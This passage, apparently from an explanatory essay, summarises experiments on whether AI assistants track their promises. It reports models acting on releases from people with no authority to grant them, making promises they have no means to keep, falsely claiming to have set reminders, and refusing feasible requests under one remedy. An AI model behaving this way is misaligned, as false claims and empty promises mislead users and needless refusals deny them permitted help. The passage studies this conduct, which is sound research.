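The list almost eliminated override in every model except Llama. But without a policy on who may cancel a promise, the models often recorded releases by people who had no power to grant them, then acted on those entries. After subtracting ordinary forgetting, Gemma's rate of unauthorized release rose from 11% to 55%. Adding a one-paragraph policy corrected much of this for three models, but only gpt-6-luna's overall accuracy improved by clearly more than the statistical uncertainty.

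No model stood to gain by altering its list, so the experiment does not test deliberate erasure. The researchers also wrote the original promises, as Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements in their games. But a particular colleague had asked for each promise and could cancel it, which makes these promises more like ordinary ones than the announcements were. The conversations were scripted, and most runs used a single sample with the models' extended reasoning turned off. When Wei and colleagues turned it on for the smaller models, override became less common, but unauthorized release became more common when there was no policy.

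### Promises with no means of keeping them

A list of promises is no use if the assistant can't act on it. A chatbot may promise to remind someone about the rent tomorrow morning, although it won't run again until that person writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out. The agent may lack a tool it needs, such as email, have no way to act at the promised time, or promise a call from a colleague that it has no way to arrange.

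Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests, mostly to send a reminder, report on later events, arrange a call from staff, deliver something later, or remember something for next time. The models ran in five set-ups. One had no tools, another had only basic tools such as a clock, and the other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to contact human staff.

Four open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have already done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, but it also judged all the replies, including its own. Human checks suggested that the judging process flagged too many failures. Tang and colleagues calculate that the open-weight rate would still be at least 31.5% without the false alarms. About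 half of the requests were hand-written templates, which produced more failures than requests from real voice-assistant and customer-support data.

They tried three remedies:

- **Telling the model what its set-up could do** cut the failure rate by about 21 percentage points when there were no tools, but made no difference when there was a scheduler.
- **Telling the model to use the right tool or say that it couldn't help** cut failures by about 41 points without tools. With a scheduler, it also made models refuse more requests that they could have carried out, by about 9 points.
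- **Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones** cut failures by about 43 points without tools and 13 with a scheduler, where refusals rose by only about 1 point.

Even with a scheduler, the open-weight models sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler, excluding replies that mainly asked for more details. Rewriting a reply could remove the promise but did not set the reminder.

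A penalty for breach can prevent an empty promise only if it affects the agent's decision to promise, because by the day the promise falls due, the agent has no way to keep it. The fault also lies in making the promise, since it leaves the user wrongly believing that someone has arranged the reminder. An agent that loses 3 for every breach and gains nothing by promising can avoid the penalty by never promising anything, so its designer also has to give useful promises some value.

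Both experiments test whether an agent can track its promises and its means of keeping them, not why promises bind. An assistant designed only to avoid disappointing Alice would have to know whether she wanted the room, and one designed to respect her authority over the promise would have to know whether she had released it from the promise. Either would need an accurate list of its promises and some way to act when the agenda was ready.
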